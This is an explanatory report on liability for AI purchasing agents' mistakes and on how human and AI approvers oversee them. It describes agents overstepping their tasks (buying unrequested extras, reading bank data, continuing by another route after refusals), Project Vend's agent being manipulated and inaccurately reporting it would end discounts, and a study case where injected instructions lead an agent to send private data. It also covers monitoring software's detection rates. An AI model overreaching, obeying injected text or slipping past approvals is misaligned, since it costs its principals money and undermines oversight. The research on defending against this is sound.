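The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law that every state except New York has adopted, strengthens the seller's position. Under Section 14, two companies' software can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what it did. According to the official comments, the necessary intention comes from how people program and use the machine. One example is a computer that orders goods when stock runs low.

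The drafters described such software as a tool of the person who uses it. They also foresaw that it might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left the courts to adapt the definition. Proskauer notes a difficulty with the idea that intention comes from programming and use, because the developer does most of the programming and may want something different from the user. For example, the developer could make the agent favour a partner's shop. It is unclear how serious such a conflict would have to be before a court let the user out of a purchase.

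Section 10 of the Act does let an individual cancel some orders made by mistake. Suppose the chef orders directly from the fishmonger's automated website and types 800 kg instead of 80, and the site accepts the order without giving the chef a chance to correct it. The chef can cancel the order by promptly telling the fishmonger about the mistake and following reasonable instructions for returning the fish, provided the chef has not used or benefited from it.

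According to the comments, this escape isn't available if the goods change in value before the buyer can return them, so it may be useless once fresh fish has arrived. The wording doesn't limit the rule to consumers, but it leaves some doubt about whether a company could rely on its employee's mistake.

The same protection doesn't apply when the firm's own agent makes the mistake. The Act leaves such errors to the ordinary law of mistake, under which a buyer can usually cancel only if the seller had reason to know of the error or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A fishmonger who normally sells the firm 30 kg a week should suspect that an order for 3,000 kg is wrong, but could reasonably assume that an order for 80 kg was for an event such as a wedding.

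The consequences of a typing mistake can depend on whose software receives it. Suppose the manager mistakenly tells the firm's agent to buy 80 kg instead of 30, and the agent passes the order on accurately. Section 10 wouldn't apply, because it covers only an individual's errors in dealing with someone else's electronic agent. It might apply if the manager had made the same mistake in a chat with the fishmonger's ordering assistant, and the assistant had offered no chance to correct it.

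The two companies can also agree on a procedure for detecting errors by people or machines. For example, the fishmonger could agree to send back a summary of any order above 50 kg, and the firm could agree to have its software compare the summary with the chef's request. If the fishmonger skips a summary that would have revealed the mistake, the firm can avoid the order.

### Does a confirmation step shift the loss?

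A confirmation step shifts some of the loss to the person who confirms. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws intended this for sellers' websites. Its comments describe a screen that repeats everything the buyer entered before the order goes through. A buyer who has seen this screen can no longer avoid the order under section 10 and has to rely on the law of mistake. Sellers therefore have a legal reason to add the screen, which also prevents mistakes.

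An approval request from the buyer's own agent probably has a similar effect in a dispute with the agent's provider. If the agent books a nonrefundable van without approval, the firm can argue that it never agreed to that condition. That argument is very weak if the manager approved a request showing "nonrefundable, $180", even if the manager looked only at the price. The alert on Mondaq recommends that providers require approval for unusual purchases and record what the user reviewed, partly to strengthen their defence in disputes.

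The catering firm is still better off approving orders. It gives up very little against the fishmonger, because the agent's order binds the firm whether or not anybody reviewed it. It may give up a claim against the provider, but the provider's terms may already limit that claim to a few hundred dollars, which is less than the $2,400 mistake that approval could prevent.

The fairest rule would let a confirmation shift responsibility only for what the screen showed. A manager who approves "salmon, 80 kg, $2,400" has had no chance to correct a delivery date that the screen left out. Section 10 offers some support, because its rule depends on whether the system gave the individual an opportunity to prevent or correct the error. A court would have to apply it by analogy, since the section concerns the other party's system. The firm should keep a copy of each approval screen, because even a signed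 mandate may not show everything the manager saw.

If approvals protect the provider, the provider has an incentive to request them too often, because even a request about a small purchase, such as a box of napkins, creates a record its lawyers can use.

### Rules from card networks and shops

Visa and Mastercard have started to set conditions for agents' purchases. According to a Mondaq alert, Visa requires companies that let users pay through agents to register with the network, verify the user's instruction, apply controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. The alert describes both networks' rules or guidance as attempts to slow adoption, make users define what they are delegating, and keep transactions secure.

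Following these rules probably protects a provider from the network's fines, but a customer can still claim that the agent exceeded its authority or that the provider broke its contract. The rules could affect who wins such a claim. If they require the provider to keep a record of the instruction, the customer may be able to show that it asked for a refrigerated van.

Some retailers, including Target, have terms that treat an agent's choices as the customer's own, PYMNTS reports. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act already makes the user responsible for most unwanted orders, so these terms add little. They don't stop the customer from making a claim against the agent's provider, and they can't remove the section 10 exception for an individual's own mistake, because the Act doesn't let the parties change that rule by agreement.

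Other shops would rather keep agents out. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. In March 2026, a federal court in California temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's site. The court found that a user's permission doesn't override a merchant's express prohibition, according to a Mondaq article from the time.

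The Ninth Circuit overturned that injunction on August 4, 2026. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes the decision as the first federal appeals ruling on such access. According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*, the court reasoned that the user accesses Amazon's computers, because the assistant works through the user's own browser and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court was also concerned that a broad reading of the anti-hacking law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

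Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the ruling was still in place in September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then continued with an amended lawsuit. By December 1, a judge had dismissed parts of it but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

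The case is about access to computers and doesn't establish who pays for a wrong purchase. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* points out that it does suggest a developer isn't automatically responsible for everything its agent does. But the court limited its decision to the facts before it, and the result might be different for an agent that runs on its provider's servers. Amazon can still use its terms of service and technical barriers against agents, so a caterer that relies on an agent there needs another way to order.

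### European product liability and the AI Act

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they weren't careless. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and it treats software as a product, so it can cover a purchasing agent. But it wouldn't compensate a catering firm for unwanted salmon, because only individuals can claim, and only for injury, lost data, or damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work. It doesn't cover money wasted on an unwanted purchase, even when the buyer is a consumer.

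Under the directive, the guest who eats the cashew pesto might have a claim against the agent's manufacturer if a defect in the agent led it to choose cashews for a nut-free order. The manufacturer couldn't exclude this liability in its terms. The guest could probably also claim against the caterer, which made the dish and should have read the label on the tub.

For unwanted purchases, EU buyers rely mainly on contract law and consumer rights. The 14-day right to withdraw resolves many consumers' disputes without anyone having to decide whether the agent made a mistake, but it doesn't cover business buyers such as caterers. The European Commission proposed a directive to make it easier to claim compensation when someone's fault led an AI system to cause harm, but withdrew it in 2025.

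The EU's AI Act doesn't generally require a person to oversee an agent's purchases. The human oversight duty in Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. These include systems used as safety components in certain products and systems used for listed purposes, such as hiring people or assessing their creditworthiness. Buying fish is not a listed purpose, but the duty could apply if the agent also did other work, such as assigning shifts to drivers based on their behaviour. Otherwise, the firm decides whether to require approval.

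### Who should pay for an unwanted order?

Making the user pay is the simplest rule and close to the present one. The user chose the agent, wrote the instruction and keeps the goods. A firm that pays for its agent's mistakes also has a good reason to set spending limits. But the user can't repair the agent. Suppose a fault makes it choose the wrong delivery date once in 1,000 orders, and each mistake costs $100. Users lose an average of ten cents an order, so few would do much about it. A provider that handles ten million orders a year could prevent $1 million of losses a year by fixing the fault once.

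If the provider had to pay, it would have a strong incentive to make that repair. It could also spread the remaining losses across its customers through its prices. But it would struggle to tell the agent's mistakes from customers' changes of mind. A customer whose banquet is cancelled could claim to have wanted a refundable van all along. The provider would probably charge more to cover such claims, or protect itself by requesting approval for everything.

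Merchants can sometimes undo a mistake more cheaply than anyone else, because a shop can put returned napkins back on the shelf. They also control how clearly they show their terms. But the merchant never saw the chef's message and couldn't know the agent had misread it. The Mondaq article describes merchants as unwilling to pay for ambiguity in what someone else delegated to an agent. It also says that large merchants can use contracts to shift this risk to the agent's platform, but small ones often lack the bargaining power. A small fishmonger would find it especially hard to take back 80 kg of salmon that nobody can resell.

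The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that losses should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. When an agent buys the wrong thing, the user might pay if the instruction was unclear, the provider if the agent ignored a clear one, and the merchant if it hid a fee. Each would then have a reason to fix the problems it controls. But someone has to establish what happened in every dispute, and each company may hold only part of the record. For a $180 order, the investigation could easily cost more than the loss.

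Fixed rules for common mistakes would probably keep most of this benefit at a lower cost. For example, the provider could pay when an order breaks a condition recorded in the user's instruction, and the user could pay otherwise. Software could decide many of these claims by comparing the instruction with the order. The user would still bear the loss for the flight with the one-hour connection, which seems harsh, but they could specify a longer connection next time.

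### What the firm can limit by contract or insurance

Even before lawmakers choose a rule, the catering firm can tell its regular suppliers in writing that orders above $1,000 are valid only with a manager's approval. A supplier that knows about this limit will find it much harder to argue that it trusted the agent's larger orders. The firm can also ask for a short cancellation period after each order, which costs a fishmonger little if the fish hasn't left yet.

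Suppliers and software providers also use contracts to limit their liability. Under section 2-719 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a seller can usually exclude liability for a business buyer's indirect losses, such as the lost profit on a ruined wedding dinner, unless the exclusion is unconscionable. Software providers often cap their liability at the fees paid over the past year. If the firm pays $30 a month for its agent, the cap would be $360.

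Carriers' limits can be lower still. UPS and FedEx normally limit their liability for a US parcel to $100 unless the shipper pays extra to declare a higher value. That may not help with fish, because the shipper bears the risk when UPS carries goods that need protection from heat or cold. For other carriers, section 7-309 of the Code allows a limit if the price depends on the value of the goods and the shipper has a chance to declare a higher value.

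International limits often depend on weight. The CMR convention, which covers much of Europe's cross-border road transport, sets the limit at 8.33 special drawing rights per kilogram. A special drawing right is an international unit worth somewhat more than a dollar, so the limit for 80 kg of salmon is less than $1,000. The Montreal Convention's limit for air cargo is 26 special drawing rights per kilogram, which would cover the full $2,400.

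Insurance can cover some of what remains. A cargo policy may pay for fish that spoils when a refrigeration unit breaks down, often only if someone kept temperature records. It normally won't pay for fish that arrives fresh on the wrong Friday, because the goods weren't damaged. Liability insurance covers claims by other people, such as the guest with the nut allergy. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, so the firm should ask its insurer whether the policy covers harm caused by an agent's mistake.

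Suppose the $2,400 of wedding salmon arrives warm and the kitchen has to throw it away. The fish came in four boxes. Any hired courier limits its liability to $100 a box, and the agent's provider limits its own to $360. If the firm has no insurance, how much of the loss it bears depends on why the fish got warm.

| What spoiled the salmon | Who may owe the firm money | Most it could recover | Loss left with the firm |
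|---|---|---|---|
| The fishmonger's van broke down, and the fishmonger had promised delivery to the kitchen | The fishmonger | $2,400 | $0 |
| A courier hired by the firm left the boxes in the sun | The courier | $400 | $2,000 |
| The agent booked an unrefrigerated van despite a written instruction | The agent's provider | $360 | $2,040 |
| The agent booked an unrefrigerated van, and nobody had told it that the fish needed cooling | Probably nobody | $0 | $2,400 |

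These figures leave out the extra cost of replacement fish. If the manager approved the van after seeing "unrefrigerated" on the screen, the firm would probably lose its claim against the provider too. A cargo policy with a $500 deductible could reduce the loss from the courier's mistake to $500. The insurer might refuse to cover the loss from the unrefrigerated van, arguing that the firm itself had sent the fish in an unsuitable vehicle.

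Suppose a specialist courier accepts responsibility for chilled goods and charges $25 to raise its limit from $400 to $2,400. The firm would recover another $2,000 if the courier spoiled the fish, so the charge is worthwhile on average only if the courier spoils more than one delivery in 80. A small firm might reasonably pay the charge before a wedding even if spoilage is rarer than that, because it would have to replace spoiled fish the same morning and could be short of cash.

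## What people notice when asked to approve

A manager's approval can weaken the catering firm's claim against the agent's provider even if the manager barely looked at the request. The firm benefits from the approval only if it is informed, meaning that the manager knows what the firm asked for, what will happen and how the two differ. If the request shows "Salmon, $2,400" but leaves out the delivery time and the chef's message, the manager can't notice that the chef wanted the fish at seven and the fishmonger may bring it at nine.

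Even a fully informed manager can see the nine o'clock delivery and wrongly approve it out of habit. Two experiments from 2026 measured how often people let an agent do something it shouldn't. One compared ways of dividing decisions between people, rules and software, and the other compared screens that showed different amounts of information.

### Approving one at a time or setting rules first

In August 2026, 113 people, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant for Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). The assistant's day had 18 actions, such as answering messages, arranging a trip to the airport and tidying up files. Eleven were necessary for the tasks participants had been given, including a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as adding $12 travel insurance, buying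 a $25 airport lounge pass and reading the user's bank transactions. Each request included a plain-language description of the action and the amount or recipient, but not whether the action was part of the task.

One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. For a second group of 44, a language model had reviewed the actions in advance. It let eight run automatically and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that were overreach. The remaining 35 people set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

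| | Approve every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Approved the $12 insurance when asked | 12 of 34 (35%) | 22 of 44 (50%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Approved the $25 lounge pass when asked | 11 of 34 (32%) | 17 of 44 (39%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |

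Standing rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action (95 percent confidence interval, 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules cut requests by about 40 percent compared with approving everything, but the 13 seconds they saved could easily be due to chance. All three groups let the assistant complete most of the necessary actions.

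The rules gave weak protection mainly because most of them left the decision to the participants. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". The assistant attempted 245 overreach actions across the 35 participants. "Never" rules blocked 31 of them and "allow" rules let 15 through. The assistant asked participants about the other 199, and they approved 133. So participants had personally approved about 90 percent of the overreach that went ahead. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked only overreach, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

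An "ask" rule, such as Wagman's proposed instruction "nothing nonrefundable without asking me", postpones the decision. Wagman's rule would make the agent stop before booking a nonrefundable van, but it protects the firm only if the manager reads the request and knows when to refuse.

It's less clear why the people with standing rules approved so much when the assistant asked. Part of the difference could come from who received the requests. Everyone in the other two groups had to decide on the insurance, while people in the rules group saw it only if they had chosen "ask" for spending. But that excluded only four people. Even if all four had refused, 19 of 35 people (54 percent) would have approved the insurance, compared with 35 percent of the group asked to approve every action. Yan's data don't explain the rest of the difference. Participants reported a high sense of control under all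 three designs, so a manager who feels in control of the agent may still be letting a lot through.

Approving overreach isn't always a mistake, either. A traveller may want the $12 insurance, and a chef may want the lemons the agent suggested to go with the salmon. Yan classified actions by whether the task required them, not by whether the participant wanted them, so the share of overreach blocked isn't quite the catch rate used earlier to set an approval threshold. Still, some participants approved actions they had ruled out when asked, before the simulated day, what the assistant should be allowed to do. In the rules group, 56 of the later requests were for overreach that the same person had said the assistant should never do, and participants approved 24 of them. Some may have changed their minds once they saw the details.

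The experiment has several other weaknesses. Yan was the only author, and the day was scripted, with no real money at stake. Yan assigned the first participants to groups at random, but later recruited more people and put them all in the rules group. Among the 94 people recruited first, the difference between standing rules and approving everything was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, but only 16 of the 94 had set rules. The three designs also differed in several ways at once, so the result applies to each design as a whole.

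The four categories were also broad. The $35 ride and the $25 lounge pass both counted as spending, so "allow" would have permitted the lounge pass and "never" would have blocked the ride. The catering firm can write narrower rules, such as letting the agent book its usual courier for up to $200 but never buy insurance, memberships or other extras that nobody requested. The agent then wouldn't need to ask the manager about either kind of purchase.

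### How a harmless last step can complete a forbidden plan

A request can look reasonable and still be the last step in something the user has prohibited. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reconciles supplier invoices. The user tells it to send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file called "report.csv", which it then asks to send to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains the rows the user wanted to keep private.

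The same thing can happen with a delivery. Suppose the chef tells the agent to keep the wedding salmon refrigerated the whole way. The agent accepts the fishmonger's offer to leave the boxes on an outdoor loading dock at five in the morning, then asks the manager to approve a refrigerated van that will collect them at seven. The courier is reliable, the price is normal and the van is refrigerated, but combined with the earlier arrangement, the booking leaves the fish outside for two hours.

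Hossain and colleagues built the Cumulative Consent Ledger, an approval screen for such cases, around four design principles. These principles would apply to the van as follows.

The screen should first repeat the user's instruction word for word, so the manager can compare the booking with "keep it refrigerated the whole way" instead of relying on memory. It should then show the exact action the software will take, including the courier, pickup time and address. These details should come from the system's records, because the agent's description might be wrong. If any of them change after the manager approves, the software has to check again.

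The third principle is to state the combined result of the earlier steps and the proposed action. For the van, that might be "The fish will be on the dock from five until seven, and then in a refrigerated van." The agent leaves the manager to decide whether this breaks the chef's instruction. Finally, the manager should be able to check every claim. The statement could link to the fishmonger's message about the dock, and if the agent doesn't know whether the dock is refrigerated, it should tell the manager.

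To test the design, the researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, for 960 in total, about email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement. Half of the requests would have broken the user's instructions. Some of these violations were visible in the request itself, while others arose only in combination with earlier steps.

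| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Details, user's instruction and full history in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

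People with the short description approved more than half of the unsafe requests. With the fullest and best-organised screen, they approved about a quarter, but they took twice as long and refused more legitimate requests. They also found the work harder, and their average score on a mental workload scale rose from 27.3 to 43.0.

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The first three screens account for 22.5 of the 30.8 percentage points by which unsafe approvals fell. The exact details alone reduced unsafe approvals by almost 12 points and added about seven seconds per decision, which seems worthwhile for any order large enough to need a manager. The third screen added both the user's instruction and the full history, so the study can't separate their effects. Separating them would have been useful, because repeating the chef's message takes one line while a full history can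 take a page.

It is uncertain whether organising the same facts better reduces unsafe approvals. Participants approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the organised screen and 39 of 120 with the chronological log. After adjustment, the estimated reduction was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95 percent interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. A firm shouldn't count on this reduction when deciding how much checking its agent needs. The organised screen didn't help when the violation depended on a link across several earlier steps, as each group approved seven of 30 such requests. The evidence that organisation saves time is somewhat better, since the interval for the 5.4-second saving just excludes zero.

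Suppose that 3 of every 100 kitchen orders are wrong and a manager refuses orders at the same rates as the volunteers. With the organised screen instead of the short description, the manager would stop about one more wrong order per 100, but would also refuse almost six more good ones. The volunteers were probably more suspicious than a real manager would be, because half of their requests were unsafe. Still, the calculation is another reason to let the manager ask the chef before refusing.

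The organised screen also depends on software that can work out the consequence correctly. In a separate test with 120 violations, the researchers' monitoring software flagged 107, missed seven and marked the other six as lacking enough evidence to judge. Its detection rate for violations that depended on earlier steps fell from 86.2 to 63.8 percent when part of the record was missing. A caterer's records often have such gaps, for example when the fishmonger mentions the loading dock by phone. A confidently worded summary that omits the call could be worse than a plain request, since the manager would have less reason to ask questions.

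But the firm doesn't have to show every violation to a person. When Hossain and colleagues let the monitor block actions automatically, successful attacks on two small language models fell from 110 to 13 out of 240, while completed legitimate tasks fell only from 214 to 206 out of 240. The catering firm could have its software reject any van booking that leaves a gap between the fishmonger's handover and the courier's pickup, and ask the manager only when one of the times is unknown.

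### Does asking too often make people careless?

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny when people are asked to approve things too often. Because of it, the manager might study the first salmon order of the month and barely glance at the twentieth. To show that it happens, a researcher would have to measure whether the same people miss more mistakes as requests accumulate. A rising approval rate isn't enough evidence, because the agent might be getting better or the reviewer might have learned which orders are safe.

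The best measurements come from software development rather than purchasing. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people on the development platform GitHub who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. Between the first and last tenth, comments on specific lines of code fell from an average of 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval rates for code written by people in the same projects didn't rise over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

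The researchers think habituation explains this better than well-founded trust, because reviewers who merely trusted the agents more would have kept inspecting the code as thoroughly. But comments are an imperfect measure of inspection, since even a careful reviewer would find less to comment on if the agents' code improved. The researchers had no direct measure of code quality, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved. The median time before a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, possibly because reviewers had longer queues rather than because they spent longer on each piece of code.

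*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up, slightly weakens the case for fatigue. It analysed about 10,000 comments from the same data to test whether reviewers' language also became more careless. It measured word variety, how unpredictable the wording was, the amount of technical detail, and whether a comment asked a question or suggested a change. None of the four measures declined steadily. Individual reviewers' comments changed over time, but not in a common direction. So reviewers approved more and commented less often, but the comments they did write were about as long and specific as before.

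Some people also report becoming less careful. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. About 48 percent of the 107 said they read requests carefully, 34 percent that they skim them and 21 percent that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reviewing defeats the purpose of a fast tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

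The true figures could be higher, since people may not notice their own inattention or want to admit it. But some of this carelessness may be sensible. About 77 percent said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This suggests that many people save their attention for actions that could do damage, as a manager does when skimming napkin orders and studying fish orders.

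Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93 percent of its permission requests. It is hard to judge fatigue from that rate without knowing how many of the requests deserved approval. If 97 percent of the catering agent's orders are correct, a manager who never makes a mistake will approve 97 percent of them.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports about agents that handle files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of requests in one session. In 31, including a few of those 80, the approval requests didn't explain what the action would do. The reports illustrate how people come to abandon approval, but not how often, because people who report problems aren't a representative sample of users.

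Companies that build agents often treat approval fatigue as an established fact. Anthropic and Perplexity both called it a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation on agent security. Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or more uncertain actions should go to a person. These companies can observe far more approvals than outside researchers can, so their opinions deserve some weight. But they also benefit commercially when customers accept fewer interruptions, and asserting that people stop paying attention doesn't measure how many mistakes they miss. Anthropic's published data on how people use its agents are more mixed. Experienced users approve actions automatically more often, but they also interrupt the agent more often.

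Yan's experiment is also inconclusive. The group that received the most requests blocked the most overreach, the opposite of what we would expect from fatigue, but 18 decisions in a few minutes are probably too few to tire anyone. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to be the main danger when violations are rare, as they are at the catering firm. Neither experiment tested people under those conditions.

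The catering firm should therefore assume that its manager's attention may decline, without assuming a particular rate. It can detect a decline by using the deliberately wrong baskets suggested earlier and comparing the manager's catch rate in January with the rate in June. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes rotating reviewers between tasks, rewarding careful review rather than speed, and separating the person who approves from anyone who benefits from the approval. A small kitchen may have nobody to rotate with, but it can avoid praising the manager for answering quickly. It can also make each request easier to read, which is worth doing whether or not fatigue is the problem.

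### A better request for the wedding salmon

A poor approval request for the Harper wedding might look like this.

> Place order with Harbour Fish? Total: $2,400. Approve or refuse.

Harbour Fish is the firm's usual fishmonger, and the price looks about right for a wedding, so a busy manager will probably approve the request. But it omits the quantity, delivery time and terms, so it would look the same if the agent had ordered the fish for the wrong Friday.

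| Part of the request | What the manager sees |
|---|---|
| If you approve | The firm will owe $2,400 for salmon that may arrive two hours later than the chef asked. |
| Chef's instruction | "80 kg of salmon for the Harper wedding, Friday the 12th at seven." |
| Different from the instruction | Delivery is between seven and nine, not at seven. |
| Changed since the last order | 80 kg instead of 30 kg. Same price per kilogram. Harbour Fish no longer gives credit for short weight. |
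| Supplier and goods | Harbour Fish, 80 kg of fresh salmon, no substitutes |
| Total cost | $2,400, including delivery |
| Cancellation and refund | Full refund until noon on Thursday the 11th. After that, only if Harbour Fish agrees. |
| Delivery address | The firm's kitchen at 14 Mill Street. Harbour Fish bears the loss if the fish is damaged on the way. |
| Possible answers | Approve, ask the chef, change the order, or refuse |

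The manager can now consider two problems that don't appear in the poor request. The chef may be able to start cooking at nine, or may need the fish at seven because the guests arrive at noon. Without credit for short weight, the firm would also pay for any missing fish, so the manager may want to call Harbour Fish before the cancellation deadline.

The consequence and the differences from the last order come first because the manager most needs to read them. The address and supplier will be the same on most orders, and people tend to stop reading lines that never change. The software should still display both, since an old address would send the goods to the wrong place, but it should move the address to the top if it has changed. If nothing has changed, the software should show that in a few words and leave out reassuring details.

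The approval request should include the chef's original message, copied automatically. If the agent writes a summary instead and has misread the date, the summary and the basket will match because both contain the same mistake. The quantity, price and terms should also come directly from the fishmonger's checkout data. If the fishmonger's system doesn't give a cancellation deadline, the request should show the deadline as "unknown", because a manager may not notice a missing line.

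Hossain and colleagues' experiment supports showing the exact details in this request and, less clearly, the original instruction and the combined consequence. Salerno and colleagues recommend that requests show whether an action can be undone, based on practitioners' accounts of how they decide. None of these studies tested a line about changes since the last order. It's a reasonable addition for a kitchen that buys the same things every week, but it could do harm if the previous order was wrong and the manager takes "no changes" as proof that the new one is right.

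The firm also has to decide what a refusal means. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from a coding agent, which then continued the task another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. If the manager refuses the salmon from Harbour Fish, the catering agent might order it from another fishmonger. That would help if the manager objected to the delivery time, but not if the client had cancelled the wedding. The refusal screen should offer a choice between "find another supplier" and "don't buy salmon for this event".

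Yan suggests that software could detect when someone repeatedly approves the same kind of request and offer to turn this into a narrower standing rule. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may come from habit or time pressure instead of a real preference. Suppose the manager has approved the same napkin order ten times. The approvals alone don't show that the orders were right, so before the software offers to stop asking, it should check that the napkins arrived as ordered and that the kitchen used them.

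## When another AI system does the approving: evidence from agent-run shops

For most of the catering firm's small orders, a review by the manager costs more than it saves. The firm could instead use an AI approver, which is a second AI system, separate from the purchasing agent, with the authority to allow or refuse a stated action. The approver would compare each basket with the chef's message, and the firm's software would place the order only if the approver allowed it.

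A fixed software rule can also allow or refuse an order without a person. It compares values, such as an order total and a $500 cap, and gives the same answer whenever the values are the same. But it can't detect that a tub of pesto contains cashews unless it checks a field that lists the ingredients. An AI approver could read the label and connect it with the chef's request for something nut-free.

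Some agents have no separate approver and decide for themselves when to ask a person, so the model that chose the pesto must also judge whether that choice might be wrong. In Yan's experiment, a language model could approve an action or refer it to a person, but could not refuse it.

### Cheap attention and shared mistakes

An AI approver can answer within seconds at five in the morning, and it can read the terms of the hundredth order as fully as those of the first. If it cost two cents an order, reviewing the firm's 80 small orders each week would cost $1.60, compared with $320 for the manager's time.

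The startup Andon Labs builds businesses run by agents. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven office vending machines with more than 500 users. Staff could follow almost every customer conversation, but not all of the agents' reasoning, tool calls and messages to each other, so the company had other language models watch for misbehaviour and report it. To save money, the company showed these models only a short stretch of messages at a time, so they often couldn't check whether an agent was telling the truth.

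Andon Labs' founders expect economic pressure to remove people from such decisions anyway, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*. The company's Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, calls safety from human oversight "a mirage". The approach in the 2025 safety report was more cautious and kept a person at the final purchasing step until the models and controls could withstand manipulation.

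The main argument against an AI approver is that it may make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose the agent gets 30 of 1,000 orders wrong, and the approver reviewing all 1,000 caught 90 percent of errors in a test. If the real errors resemble those in the test, three get through. But if 20 of the 30 happen because both models misread "next Friday" in the same way, the approver misses all 20. It catches nine of the other ten, so 21 get through.

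An outsider may also be able to manipulate both systems with the same text. If the approver checks an order against the napkin seller's page, it also reads any instructions hidden there.

### How the first agent-run shop lost money

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs tested an AI agent by having it run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. In the first phase, which Anthropic described in June 2025, the agent was nicknamed Claudius and ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. It could stock almost anything employees requested, including tungsten cubes. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes instructions that told the agent it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero and that it should not order far more than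 the machine and its storage could hold.

People did the physical work. Claudius believed it was emailing wholesalers, but Andon Labs played that role, and its staff also restocked the fridge.

Claudius lost money mainly by being too generous to customers. It quoted prices for metal cubes without researching their cost, and its steepest loss came from buying many cubes to sell for less than it had paid. Employees also talked it into offering discount codes. When one employee questioned the codes, it announced it would end them, but it offered them again within days. It also did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online.

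The people at Andon Labs didn't prevent these losses. Having a person in the process adds little protection when their job is to fill the order rather than question it.

### An AI supervisor that usually agreed

The second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. According to Anthropic's December post on this phase, *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius also gained tools to track customers and orders, see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. But it still had no payment interface, because Anthropic wanted it to check with a person before every purchase.

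Anthropic also gave Claudius a supervising "CEO" agent named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and announced that all financial decisions needed its approval. People still handled the purchases, so the published figures mostly cover Seymour Cash's decisions about concessions to customers.

Once the supervisor was in place, discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of items given away fell by half. The supervisor refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many, or almost 90 percent. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both meant giving up all the revenue from a sale. The high approval rate could be reasonable if most requests were sound, but here the supervisor reduced one kind of loss while allowing more of another. A caterer's AI approver could likewise reject expensive fish but accept cheaper fish on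 very bad terms.

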